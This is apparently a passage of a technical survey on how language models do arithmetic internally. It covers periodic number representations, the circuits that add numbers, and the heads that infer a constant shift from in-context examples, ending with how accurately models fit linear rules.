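The numbers 5, 15 and 25 share the same position on the circle of period 10, so the model also needs a coarse signal of magnitude. On the circle of period 100, each unit is 3.6° and the sum lands at 54°, the position of 15. This signal can be quite imprecise, because an error of 10° would leave only the numbers from 13 to 17 possible, and 15 is the only one of these that ends in 5. The table shows how well four candidate answers match the sum on each circle, measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

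| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 115 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The short periods separate 15 from its neighbours, and the period of 100 separates it from 25. None of these periods separates 15 from 115, so the model needs the linear component or a longer period for that. Small transformers trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, also use several circles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a single circle would give high scores to the neighbours of the right answer.

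To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the helix fit of an operand's vector into a prompt with a different operand. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the matching answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 6.13 for a standard statistical compression with the same number of dimensions. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the standard compression (5.16 against 6.65). The helix therefore describes what addition uses well, but it seems to leave out something that multiplication needs, and y = 2x + 3 requires both operations.

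### The route through GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark then looked for the components that turn the two operand helices into a helix for the sum. Patching in 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads at the final position produced 83.9% of the effect of patching in all of them. The 20 heads had different roles:

| Number of heads | Main layers | What they write at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9–14 | The operand helices |
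| 4 | 15–18 | A mixture of the operand and sum helices |
| 5 | 24–26 | The sum helix, directly to the output |

Only the four mixed heads could help compute the sum, and the MLP layers had more influence overall. Patching in 11 of the 28 MLP layers was enough to achieve 95% of the effect of patching in all of them. MLP layers 14–18 mostly read the operands and build the sum helix, while layers 19–27 mostly read the sum helix and raise the logit of the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, following earlier research on small transformers.

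The evidence about the inputs and outputs of the middle MLP layers is good, but the evidence about how the layers compute one from the other is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the layers use trigonometric identities like the one above, but they could not isolate that computation. The sum helix also had less causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, even though Llama got 98% of the sums right and GPT-J only 80.5%.

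### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues came to a different conclusion by looking at individual neurons, the units inside an MLP layer. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for Llama 3 8B to do most of its arithmetic. Many of them responded to patterns that a person can recognise. For example, one neuron was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of numbers in that range.

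Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic by combining small contributions from many neurons, none of which finds the answer alone. For 12 + 3, one neuron might raise the scores of numbers from 10 to 20, another those of odd numbers and another those of multiples of 5. Only 15 is raised by all three. They call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", and consider it neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorisation of sums. An algorithm sorted 91% of the important neurons into types such as "the result is in this range" or "the first operand is even".

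They tested it by switching off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on the problems that type should help with fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. A partial fall is expected if several heuristics support each answer. Errors seemed to come more from relevant neurons contributing too little than from a lack of them, since the problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons than those it got right, but these neurons added slightly less to the correct logit.

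The researchers chose the categories for this classification by eye, and a neuron only had to match a category on 60% of the inputs they compared. The knockouts are strong evidence that these neurons matter to the problems their labels describe, but weaker evidence that the neurons work independently, because an organised algorithm would also perform worse if it lost its neurons for even numbers.

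### Where the two accounts meet

The accounts differ on whether the model has a general procedure, such as a clock that gives the right answer for any pair of numbers it can represent, or a collection of learned rules that works only on the problems those rules cover. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) likewise divides research on arithmetic in language models into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic one. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of a more complex mechanism.

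At the level of single neurons, however, the two descriptions overlap. A neuron that promotes odd answers has a pattern with period 2, and one that promotes multiples of 5 has a pattern with period 5. A neuron for answers from 10 to 20 indicates the answer's approximate size. The three heuristics that picked out 15 therefore serve the same purpose as the circles in the table above. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons were also periodic in the operands and their sum.

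The clearest evidence that the accounts are compatible comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model added 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers converted 14 into February. It did this even though it represents months in a circle of 12 and might have moved six steps round it instead. The team also took the part of the residual stream that holds the result in month questions and patched it into ordinary addition prompts. The model then output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. An extra 100 is the expected error if the patched information repeats every 100 numbers. Even when the model answered a month question with the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, the patch revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases.

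Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons. They form separate clusters, each computing the sum at one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Individually the neurons look like heuristics, but together they form a general mechanism for addition. The periodic features may not be the whole mechanism, because the team had to scale them to ten times their normal size to steer the model's answers.

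Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found similar sharing in three Llama 3 models. They wrote the same problems as equations, word problems and Python code, and identified the neurons that mattered in all three formats. They then took problems that Llama 3 8B solved as code or a word problem but not as an equation, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. Because the copied activity came from a run that had already produced the right answer, the result shows where the model writes the answer but not why it failed on the equation.

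Naganna and colleagues also labelled the neurons separately in each format. Only 31% received exactly the same labels in all three, so a label such as "result between 150 and 180" may only roughly describe what a neuron does.

Models may also differ in how they add. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that the tokeniser determined whether periodic features appeared. If the answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a sum that wraps around at 1,000, which leads to circular representations. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the representations the models learned depended on the optimiser.

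### Successor heads

Adding two operands depends on MLP layers, but a single attention head can change a number by a fixed amount. Successor heads, which Gould and colleagues described in 2024, turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". Of the heads that output something other than their input, they are the most similar to copying heads. Gould and colleagues found one in Pythia-160M that attends to the previous number and predicts the next. They note that successor heads also help with acronyms, plain copying and choosing larger numbers.

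A successor head differs from a copying head in its OV circuit, which raises the logit of the next item in the series instead of the attended one. The circles suggest how one matrix could do this for many numbers. At period 10, adding 1 is always a rotation of 36°. An OV circuit can apply only linear maps, and a rotation is one. But the circuit's mapping is fixed, so a successor head could not by itself add 3 in one prompt and 4 in the next.

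### Models that only add

The most complete descriptions of arithmetic circuits come from small transformers trained only on arithmetic. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studies a one-layer model that adds two five-digit numbers. The model reads and writes one digit at a time, starting with the most significant, so it must account for carries before it reaches the digits that produce them.

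For a digit in the middle of the answer, the model's three heads attend to three neighbouring columns. One head adds the two digits in the current column, ignoring any carry. Another detects whether the next column to the right produces a carry, sums to 9, or does neither. The third detects whether the column two places to the right produces a carry. This gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP layer has memorised the right digit for each. They did not prove this step experimentally, but their account correctly predicted that the model would fail when a carry had to pass through several columns, as in 445 + 555.

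Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, overcame this failure by using deeper models and including more long carries in the training data. The algorithm they found sorts columns into three groups. A column that sums to 10 or more produces a carry, one that sums to 8 or less does not, and one that sums to 9 is uncertain until the model checks the column to its right. For 555 + 448, the columns sum to 9, 9 and 13. The first two are uncertain, but the last produces a carry that passes through both, so the answer, 1003, begins with 1.

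They trained 46 models on addition, subtraction or both, and 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. Of these, 27 could add, and all 27 contained the same sub-tasks in an order that the algorithm allows, although different models assigned the sub-tasks to different heads. In one five-digit model, they kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the rest with their averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but none when they kept 48 random components instead. In a harsher version of the test, it retained 62%. Their account of subtraction was less complete. In models that did both operations, the kept components preserved between 19% and 66% of subtraction accuracy.

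These models are unusually easy to study because they have one or two tasks, read numbers as single digits, and compute something researchers already know exact methods for. Full-sized models seem less orderly. Quirke and colleagues cite an analysis which found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku combines lookup tables with an estimate of the answer's size.

In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small model learned modular addition both with plain numbers and with variables whose values the prompt gave. Attention found the right values, and the second layer's OV circuit and MLP layer then added them. The vectors entering this MLP layer were very similar in both cases, so the same circuit could add plain numbers and the values of variables. A model that inferred a constant from examples might also be able to use such a circuit, but in this paper the prompt always stated the values.

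### Arithmetic with an example in the prompt

In *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025) studied how a solved example helps with arithmetic. A typical prompt was "1 + 3 + 4 = 8. 6 + 6 + 3 =". One solved example raised Pythia-12B's accuracy from 28.3% to 52.1%, and further examples did not help. The team then changed the example in various ways, using only questions that the model got right with the original example and wrong without it.

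| Change to the example "1 + 3 + 4 = 8" | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Numbers before the equals sign replaced with unrelated words or symbols | 69.4% |
| Wrong result, such as 15 | 37.4% |
| Right result in a different format, such as "eight" | 30.6% |
| Wrong result in a different format, such as "fifteen" | 29.2% |
| Result replaced with something other than a number | 0% |

Polyakov and colleagues conclude that the example mainly shows the model what format to use. Their tests with function vectors further support this. They averaged each vector over examples with different operations, so it was unlikely to specify any one operation. Adding a vector to prompts without an example raised Pythia-12B's accuracy on numerals from 48.6% to 64.3%, as much as a real example did. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 30% to 55% with a vector and to 76.7% with a real example.

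The table supports a more modest conclusion, because a wrong result in the right format hurt performance almost as much as a right result in the wrong format. Correctness therefore mattered too. Changing the format also led the model to answer in the wrong format, which accounts for some of the errors. Most importantly, the question already stated the operation, so the model didn't need to learn a rule from the example. Format may matter much less when the examples are the only source of the rule.

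### Separate circuits for language and arithmetic

If arithmetic has its own circuits, we may learn little about them from research on language tasks. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) tested whether the circuits are separate in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of ten tasks, they identified the 2.5% of connections between components that mattered most, then tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another. The linguistic tasks included making verbs agree with their subjects and choosing between "he" and "she".

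Calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and calculating "two times one plus three" used similar circuits, but writing "2 * 1 + 3" out in words, without calculating it, used a rather different one. The circuit therefore depended more on the task than on the symbols in the prompt. Arithmetic circuits performed poorly on linguistic tasks, and linguistic circuits performed poorly on arithmetic tasks, even for two tasks that seem closely related: finding which part of an expression to calculate first and finding the main word of a phrase.

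The separation was incomplete, since a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B for writing expressions in words could also do some arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the fixed 2.5% included connections the task did not need. They also warn that two circuits with few connections in common may still depend on the same few important ones. None of the linguistic tasks involved continuing repeated text or learning from examples, so the experiment does not show whether arithmetic shares any heads with induction.

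## Circuits that infer an added constant from examples

The prompt "12 + 3 =" includes the number to add, but in "5 → 8, 1 → 4, 2 →" the model has to infer from the examples that it should add 3. Two studies have traced how language models infer such a constant, and they come closer than any others to finding a circuit that learns a numerical rule from a prompt. One uses sums whose answers are all one too high, and the other uses pairs like 5 → 8.

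### Sums that are one too high

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren gave language models prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". To follow the examples, a model has to add the two numbers and then add one more, which gives 7 instead of the 6 of ordinary arithmetic.

Copying could give the right answer by accident, for example if the answer was 7 and "2+4=7" came earlier in the prompt. Ye and colleagues therefore built each test so that none of the example answers equalled the correct answer. They ran 100 tests with numbers up to 999 on six models, including Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Phi-4. All six learned to add the extra one at least some of the time and improved with more examples. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were almost always right after eight examples.

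Gemma 2 and Mistral did better when the correct answer appeared among the examples, so these models probably copy when they can. Without the control, some of their success would have looked like learning a rule.

### Tracing the extra one through Gemma 2

The team looked for the circuit mainly in Gemma 2 9B, using single-digit numbers. They relied on path patching, a form of patching that tests one connection at a time:

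1. Run the model on the off-by-one prompt and on an ordinary one, "1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=", and save the activations from both.
2. Choose a head and a destination, such as the output logits or the values that a later head reads.
3. In the off-by-one run, replace the head's output with its output from the ordinary run, but let the change reach only that destination.
4. Measure how far the prediction moves from 7 back towards 6.

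Path patching shows which component a head's output goes to, whereas ordinary patching shows only that the head matters somewhere downstream. Starting from the output logits, the team found ten heads that each reversed more than 2% of the examples' effect. One head in layer 39 (layers are numbered from 0 to 41) reversed 27% by itself. The team worked backwards from these ten heads and found eight more. The 18 heads form three groups.

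| Group | Heads | Layers | Where they attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 8 | 29–38 | From each example's answer to the equals sign before it |
| Function-induction heads | 6 | 25–39 | From the last equals sign to the answers in the examples |
| Consolidation heads | 4 | 40–41 | To the current token and the start token |

Ye and colleagues propose that the groups work as follows. At the equals sign in "1+1=", the model computes 2 and predicts it next, but the prompt continues with 3. At the 3, the previous-token heads attend to the equals sign and record the difference between the predicted answer and the actual one. At the last equals sign, the function-induction heads collect these records and write "add one" into the residual stream. The consolidation heads then help determine the final prediction.

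Patching gives stronger evidence for the connections between the groups than for a recorded difference. When the team added the output of the previous-token heads to a plain prompt, "2=2, 3=", the number one higher became more likely, as expected, but so did the number one lower. They think this may come from differences between the two kinds of prompt, or from averaging the outputs over several tokens. The account is also incomplete, because one of the function-induction heads is in layer 25, before all the previous-token heads, so it must get its information from somewhere else.

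### What the function-induction heads contribute

With 16 examples, Gemma 2 got 86% of the off-by-one problems right. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of the six function-induction heads with their outputs on ordinary sums, accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

The replacement outputs came from ordinary addition, so they might have pushed the model towards ordinary answers. But setting the six heads to zero gave the same result, which suggests that the rest of the model does ordinary addition by default and needs these heads to depart from it. Ablating the previous-token heads also restored ordinary addition almost completely.

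To see what each head's output does, the team added it to plain prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3, and recorded how the logits of the ten digits changed. They included three weaker heads that had narrowly missed the original cut-off. If x is the normal answer, one head raised the logit of x + 1, another raised those of all digits above x, a third lowered that of x, and a fourth lowered that of x − 1. Adding the outputs of all nine heads together made x + 1 the favoured answer. The answer therefore comes from the sum of several partial rules, much as in the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found for ordinary arithmetic.

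Changing the examples to a shift of −2, −1 or 2 changed the output of some heads. The head in layer 25 mostly contributed to shifts of two in either direction. Other heads lowered x for every shift. Some heads therefore carry the size of the shift, while others only move the model away from the ordinary answer.

These heads are also active on ordinary sums, where their combined output promoted the correct answer and suppressed the number below it. Ye and colleagues suggest that the heads normally sharpen the model's answer and perform the extra step when the examples require it.

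The consolidation heads are harder to explain. When the team added these heads' outputs to plain prompts, the combined effect favoured x over x + 1, which works against the function-induction heads. Wang found similar opposing heads in Pythia models. Removing them always raised accuracy, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, across three models and two families of digit rules. Wang also found that a group of heads that opposed the right answer under one rule supported the right answer when the task was to give antonyms. The consolidation heads may also have a different role in other tasks.

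### How much of the behaviour the circuit covers

Ye and colleagues measured the logit of the ordinary answer minus the logit of the off-by-one answer. In the full model, this difference averaged 7.17 after ordinary examples and −1.26 after off-by-one examples. When they kept the 18 heads and knocked out the others, it was 0.56 after off-by-one examples. The circuit therefore reproduced

(7.17 − 0.56) / (7.17 + 1.26) = 78.4%

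of the examples' effect. That is a large share, but the difference is still positive, so the circuit on its own slightly favours 6 over 7 on average. A further search found six heads that raised the share to 89%, which is just enough to put 7 ahead.

The team found the same three groups in Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, but the consolidation heads in Mistral were weaker and less consistent. In Llama 2, the combined output of the function-induction heads was closer to "add two" than "add one", and the model solved only 6% of the single-digit problems. An inaccurate version of the circuit may therefore explain some of the model's errors.

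### Other tasks that use the same heads

The six heads in Gemma 2 contribute to tasks other than off-by-one addition. Ye and colleagues tested sums whose answers were two too high, multiple-choice questions whose answers were one letter too late, a cipher that moved each letter two places along the alphabet, and addition in base 8. Ablating the heads substantially lowered accuracy on all four. The model still got 12% of the multiple-choice questions and 36% of the cipher problems right, but both fell to about zero when the team ablated the three weaker heads as well. Those three may be more important for letters than for numbers.

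This is good evidence that the mechanism is not specific to arithmetic. But all of the tasks involve moving an answer along a fixed order, so the mechanism may handle only shifts. Ye and colleagues do not claim that it works for functions in general.

In base-8 addition, a column carries when it reaches 8 instead of 10, so 25 + 16 is 43 instead of 41. If no column besides the units carries, the answer is the same as in ordinary arithmetic when the units digits add up to 7 or less. When they add up to 8 or more, the base-8 answer, read as an ordinary number, is 2 higher. A model could therefore solve these problems by adding normally and then adding 2 when the units digits add up to 8 or more.

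The team tested Gemma 2 on 100 prompts of each type, with 32 examples in each prompt.

| Units digits add up to | Example | Ordinary answer | Base-8 answer | Model changed the right digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 (no change) | 93% |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | 16% |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | 14% |

Most of the errors occurred because the model left the ordinary answer unchanged, which it did in 68% of the problems in the second row and 83% of those in the third. With the function-induction heads ablated, it never changed a digit. These heads therefore produce the model's adjustments, but they do not detect when one is needed. Overall accuracy would hide this failure, because even a model that cannot add in base 8 gets every problem in the first row right.

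### Adding k

In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied a task where the model must infer a constant k from examples and add it to a new number, with no other sum to compute first. In the prompt "5 → 8, 1 → 4, 2 →", for example, k is 3. The prompts covered every k from 1 to 30, and Llama-3-8B-instruct, a version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions, answered 87% of them correctly.

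To find the heads responsible, Hu and colleagues improved on the function-vector method of Todd and colleagues, which scores heads one at a time and can miss heads that have little effect unless they act together. They gave each of the model's 1,024 heads a coefficient and trained all the coefficients at once, so that the weighted sum of the heads' average outputs for a given k would make the model add k without seeing any examples. The search favoured solutions with few heads and selected 33. The sum of these heads' outputs gave an accuracy of 85%, compared with 31% for the 33 heads that scored highest on the older method. The two sets had 13 heads in common.

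The team then narrowed the set of 33 heads by fixing some of them at their average output over all values of k, which removes any information those heads carry about which k the prompt requires.

| Heads that keep their information about k | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 33 | 85% |
| Those in layers 13 and 15 | 83% |
| Three heads, one in layer 13 and two in layer 15 | 79% |
| All except those in layers 13 and 15 | 5% |

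Three heads can therefore carry almost all the information about k that the model needs. They do not perform the whole task alone, because the other 30 still supply their average output. That average could provide later layers with information common to all prompts, such as the fact that the answer is a number.

When Hu and colleagues ablated the three heads in prompts with examples, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. The model still got almost half the answers right, so other heads must be able to supply k at least some of the time.

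### A six-dimensional code for k

Each head's output is a 128-dimensional vector. Hu and colleagues averaged a head's output for each of the 30 values of k, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions accounted for 97% of the variation. When the team discarded everything outside these directions in the three heads, accuracy fell only from 79% to 76%.

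Within this six-dimensional space, they found directions along which the output rises and falls regularly as k increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. The four waves with periods of up to 10 encode the units digit of k, and the two longer ones encode its approximate size. For example, k = 3 and k = 13 have the same values on the four short waves and differ only on the two long ones. Language models represent the numbers in a sum with similar periods, but these waves represent a change to a number rather than a number in the prompt.

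Hu and colleagues tested these roles by keeping or removing parts of the code. With only the four short waves, the model usually got the units digit right even when the answer as a whole was wrong. Without them, it made many more errors in the units digit, and these accounted for almost all of its wrong answers. Removing only the wave with period 2, which separates odd numbers from even ones, made little difference, perhaps because the waves with period 10 already provide that information.

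The results were weaker in Qwen-2.5-7B, which splits numbers into digits. Its best three heads reached 29%, compared with 91% for the full prompt. Only one of them showed the regular waves, while the outputs of the other two changed abruptly between the ranges 1–10, 11–20 and 21–30. Hu and colleagues suspect the tokeniser is the cause. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, one head was enough. With that head's output multiplied by five and the other selected heads held at their averages, the model got 95% right, compared with 64% when it had the examples. Much of this model's difficulty may therefore lie in getting a strong enough signal from the prompt rather than in adding k.

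### How each example contributes

The output of an attention head is a weighted sum over positions, so Hu and colleagues could trace it back to individual tokens. If αₜ is the attention on token t, zₜ is the residual stream there and P keeps only the six directions, then token t contributes

αₜ P W_OV zₜ.

The largest contributions came from the example answers. In prompts written so that the examples disagreed, such as 5 → 8 followed by 1 → 6, the signal from each answer was closest to the code for that example's own difference, y − x. Here, the 8 would contribute 3 and the 6 would contribute 5.

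The subtraction must therefore happen before these heads act. By the time they read the 8, its residual stream already contains the difference from 5. The heads then collect the differences, weighted by attention, and something later adds the result to the new input. In terms of ordinary numbers, the calculation is

ŷ = x + Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ).

This averages differences instead of outputs, so the answer can lie outside the range of the example outputs. It also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a function vector is close to a weighted sum of vectors from the separate examples. In their word tasks, the heads spread their attention almost evenly when all the examples were equally clear.

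Hu and colleagues also suggest that later examples correct errors from earlier ones, an effect they call self-correction. Using 100 prompts for each k, they measured how strongly each of five example answers signalled the correct k, then checked whether the strengths were correlated. Most of the correlations were negative, so when one example gave a weak signal, others tended to give stronger ones.

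The effect is large for the main head. The negative correlations among its ten pairs of examples add up to −2.01 on average, and the positive ones to 0.27, for a total of −1.74. The lowest possible total for five signals is −2.5, so they cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with one another. If the five signals varied equally and had equal weight, their sum would have about 30% of the variance it would have if they were independent.

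That supports the claim that the combined signal is more stable than its parts, but it doesn't establish that later examples correct the signal from earlier ones. The same correlations would appear if later examples contributed less whenever an earlier one had already given a strong signal. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by altering the signal from the first example and checking whether the later ones change to compensate. The pattern is also less general than the rest of the account, since it was clear in only one of the three heads in Qwen.

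### Retrieving a difference from a sequence

A third study describes a closer relative of the induction head. Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, used sequences in which the numbers never repeat but the steps between them do. A short example is

10, 12, 17, 14, 50, 52, 57, …

The steps +2, +5 and −3 occur at the start, and +2 and +5 occur again after the jump to 50. The next step should therefore be −3, which gives 54. An induction head that matched numbers would have nothing to copy, but one that matched steps could match the earlier +5 and retrieve the −3 that followed it.

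From about layer 8 onwards, linear probes could decode each step from the residual stream at the later of the two numbers it separates. Chowdhury and colleagues then patched activations from one of these sequences into a sequence containing only the number 100. They inserted the residual stream from one earlier position at a time, along with the final position's query vectors, which determine where that position attends. Patching the position that held the required step made the model more likely to answer 100 plus that step, and the effect was clearest from around layer 14. The model had therefore retrieved a step from one sequence and added it to a number from another.

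This is good causal evidence that the model retrieves a step and adds it, but weaker evidence about how it finds the right step, because the patched queries already directed attention there. The model was also less reliable than the reported 99.6% of variance explained suggests. The sequences ranged up to 999 while the steps were between −9 and 9, so repeating the last number would also score very highly. The model's average error was 4.27, compared with about 5 for repeating the last number. The patching experiments used only sequences that the model had completed correctly, so they describe something it can do but often does not.

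### Why the two circuits sit at different depths

The off-by-one and add-k circuits both read a shift from the example answers and move it to the final position, but they use different heads.

| | Off-by-one addition | Add-k |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3-8B-instruct |
| Heads that carry the shift | 6 | 3 |
| Layers, counted from 0 | 25–39 of 42 | 13 and 15 of 32 |
| Accuracy before and after ablating them | 86% and 0% | 87% and 43% |

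Ye and colleagues found function-induction heads in layers 23 and 26 of Llama 3 8B, well after the heads that Hu and colleagues found in the instruction-trained version of the same model, so the difference in depth does not come only from the choice of model.

A likely reason is that in off-by-one addition the model has to compute 3 + 3 before it can add one, whereas in the add-k task the input is already in the prompt. When Ye and colleagues converted Gemma 2's intermediate layers into logits, the predictions for ordinary and off-by-one prompts stayed close together until about layer 25, which fits the model computing the ordinary sum first. In the add-k task, the model can treat k as the second number in an ordinary sum. The heads in layers 13 and 15 would then deliver k just before layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found the neurons that do addition in the closely related Llama 3.1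 8B. Those neurons use periods similar to those in the code for k. Ablating them on add-k prompts would test whether the model reuses its addition circuit.

The two sets of heads also relate differently to the function vectors described in earlier work. In Llama 2 7B, the function-induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, and the top ten function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues found are in layers 9 to 16. Ye and colleagues suggest that function-induction heads are a special case of the function-vector mechanism, used when a task has a late second step. Hu and colleagues' heads are function-vector heads by definition, because the search selected them for their ability to make the model perform the task.

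Both accounts are incomplete without the MLP layers. Ye and colleagues found that MLP layers mattered at several positions and suspect that they perform the "+1" after the heads deliver it, but left this for future research. Hu and colleagues analysed how k reaches the final position, but not how the model adds it to x. Neither study explains how the model computes the difference between the two numbers in an example, which it must do to infer the rule.

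### Whether this is a kind of induction

The attention pattern in off-by-one addition is much like that of induction. An ordinary induction head at the last equals sign would find the earlier equals signs and attend to the tokens after them, which are the example answers. The function-induction heads attend to the same tokens, and previous-token heads prepare the information at those positions, as in the standard circuit. The two circuits differ mainly in what the later heads write. An induction head would raise the logits of 3 and 5, both wrong, whereas the function-induction heads write a change to apply to 6.

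The heads are also connected differently. The standard circuit relies on K-composition, but in Gemma 2, Ye and colleagues traced the connection through the values, which determine what a head moves. This is called V-composition, and it made little difference in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model.

The resemblance alone is not strong evidence that function induction develops from copying. Any head that learns from examples has to read their answers, and in this format the answers always follow an equals sign. It would help to know whether the function-induction heads also copy repeated random text, or did so earlier in training, as Yin and Steinhardt found for many function-vector heads. Ye and colleagues suggest studying this.

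The add-k heads are less similar to induction heads. They also attend to answers, but they collect differences, and every pair gives the same difference k, so they do not need an example whose input matches the new one. The circuit that Chowdhury and colleagues describe is the most similar of the three, because it appears to match the latest step with an earlier one and retrieve what followed.

These circuits differ from successor heads, whose weights fix the size of their step. *Successor Heads* (2023) defines a successor head as one whose OV circuit favours the next item for more than half of the items tested, such as weekdays and number words. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports a head that favours the next item for 87% of numerals from 1 to 97, compared with about 3% for an average head. The output of the function-induction and add-k heads changes with the shift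 shown in the examples, so the prompt must determine the step.

It is therefore reasonable to call function induction an extension of the induction circuit, but only in how its heads find and move information. Function induction also has a separate arithmetic mechanism, which copying does not need, that first subtracts within the examples and afterwards adds to the new input.

### Why a constant shift is much less than regression

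Inferring k is a very simple case of fitting a line, because the slope is always 1. For y = 2x + 3, which also has a slope to find, the add-k calculation would take these differences from the usual examples:

| Example | y − x |
|---|---|
| 1 → 5 | 4 |
| 2 → 7 | 5 |
| 4 → 11 | 7 |

Their average is 5.33, so with equal weights the method would answer 11.33 for x = 6, where the rule gives 15. For x = 10 it would answer 15.33 instead of 23. Both answers are higher than any example output, which copying could not produce, but the method still has the wrong slope.

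The code for k also seems poorly suited to noisy data, where examples disagree. Suppose one example suggests a shift of 2 and another a shift of 4. On a circle with period 10, the average of their codes points towards 3. But the wave with period 2 has the same value for 2 and 4, so its average still indicates an even number. A code like this works well when every example gives the same whole number, but averaging the codes for different shifts does not always produce the code for the average shift.

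The experiments also covered few shifts. Hu and colleagues used 30, and Ye and colleagues' circuit analysis of addition used only four, on single digits. All were familiar whole numbers, so a model might recognise which shift applies without having a general way to estimate a constant. In a wider test, with shifts of up to 10 in either direction, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 were less accurate on larger shifts.

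A model can score well on one shift without using its examples. Ye and colleagues trained small transformers on an equal mixture of ordinary sums and sums that were two too high. The networks scored only 16% and 11% on these two tasks, but 76% on off-by-one sums, which they had never seen. They had apparently learned to add one to every sum, whatever the examples showed, as a compromise between the two training tasks.

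Base-8 addition is a little closer to learning a slope, because the shift depends on the input. The model has to add either 0 or 2, according to the units digits, and Gemma 2 usually failed to add the 2 even after 32 examples. For y = 2x + 3, the shift from input to output is x + 3, which changes with every new x.

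## Whether circuit analysis can reach regression in language models

Some pretrained language models learn slopes from their prompts about as accurately as ordinary linear regression does, but the circuits traced so far explain only constant shifts. To explain how a model learns slopes, researchers would have to find where it stores a slope and show that it uses that slope for every input.

### How accurately language models fit numbers

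In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave 12 language models number pairs as plain text and compared the models with standard statistical methods. For linear rules, they drew the coefficients at random between 0 and 100 and provided 50 examples. One task had three inputs, only one of which affected the output.

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
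| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Beating a random forest is weak evidence here, because random forests average example outputs and so fit straight lines badly. Linear regression is a more informative baseline. The team rounded inputs to two decimal places, which changes each one by 0.0025 on average. With an average coefficient of 50, rounding alone would cause an error of about 0.125, so Claude 3 Opus was close to the best possible result. Copying the output of the nearest example would leave an error of roughly 2 to 3, even for a model that had identified which input mattered. Claude 3 Opus must have done something better than copying, but GPT-4's error is no smaller than copying would give.

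The models also did well on several curves. On one that oscillates around a rising line, eight of the ten best methods were language models. They struggled when neural networks with random weights generated the outputs, but still usually beat simple guesses such as the average output. This may be because language models do best on functions that resemble familiar formulas, or because random networks are harder to learn.

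Least squares gives the same line whatever the order of the examples or the wording of the question. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave GPT-4o and other language models a few points from an unknown function and found that the predictions changed with the order of the points and the wording of the question. A correct description of the type of function improved the predictions, and a wrong one made them worse. Asking for each value separately produced different curves from asking for all the values in one list.

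Some models' predictions followed a straight line, or a steadily rising or falling curve, even without any examples. These trends could persist for inputs as large as 10,000. A sensible extrapolation is therefore weak evidence that a model has estimated a slope, unless its predictions change in the right way when the examples change.

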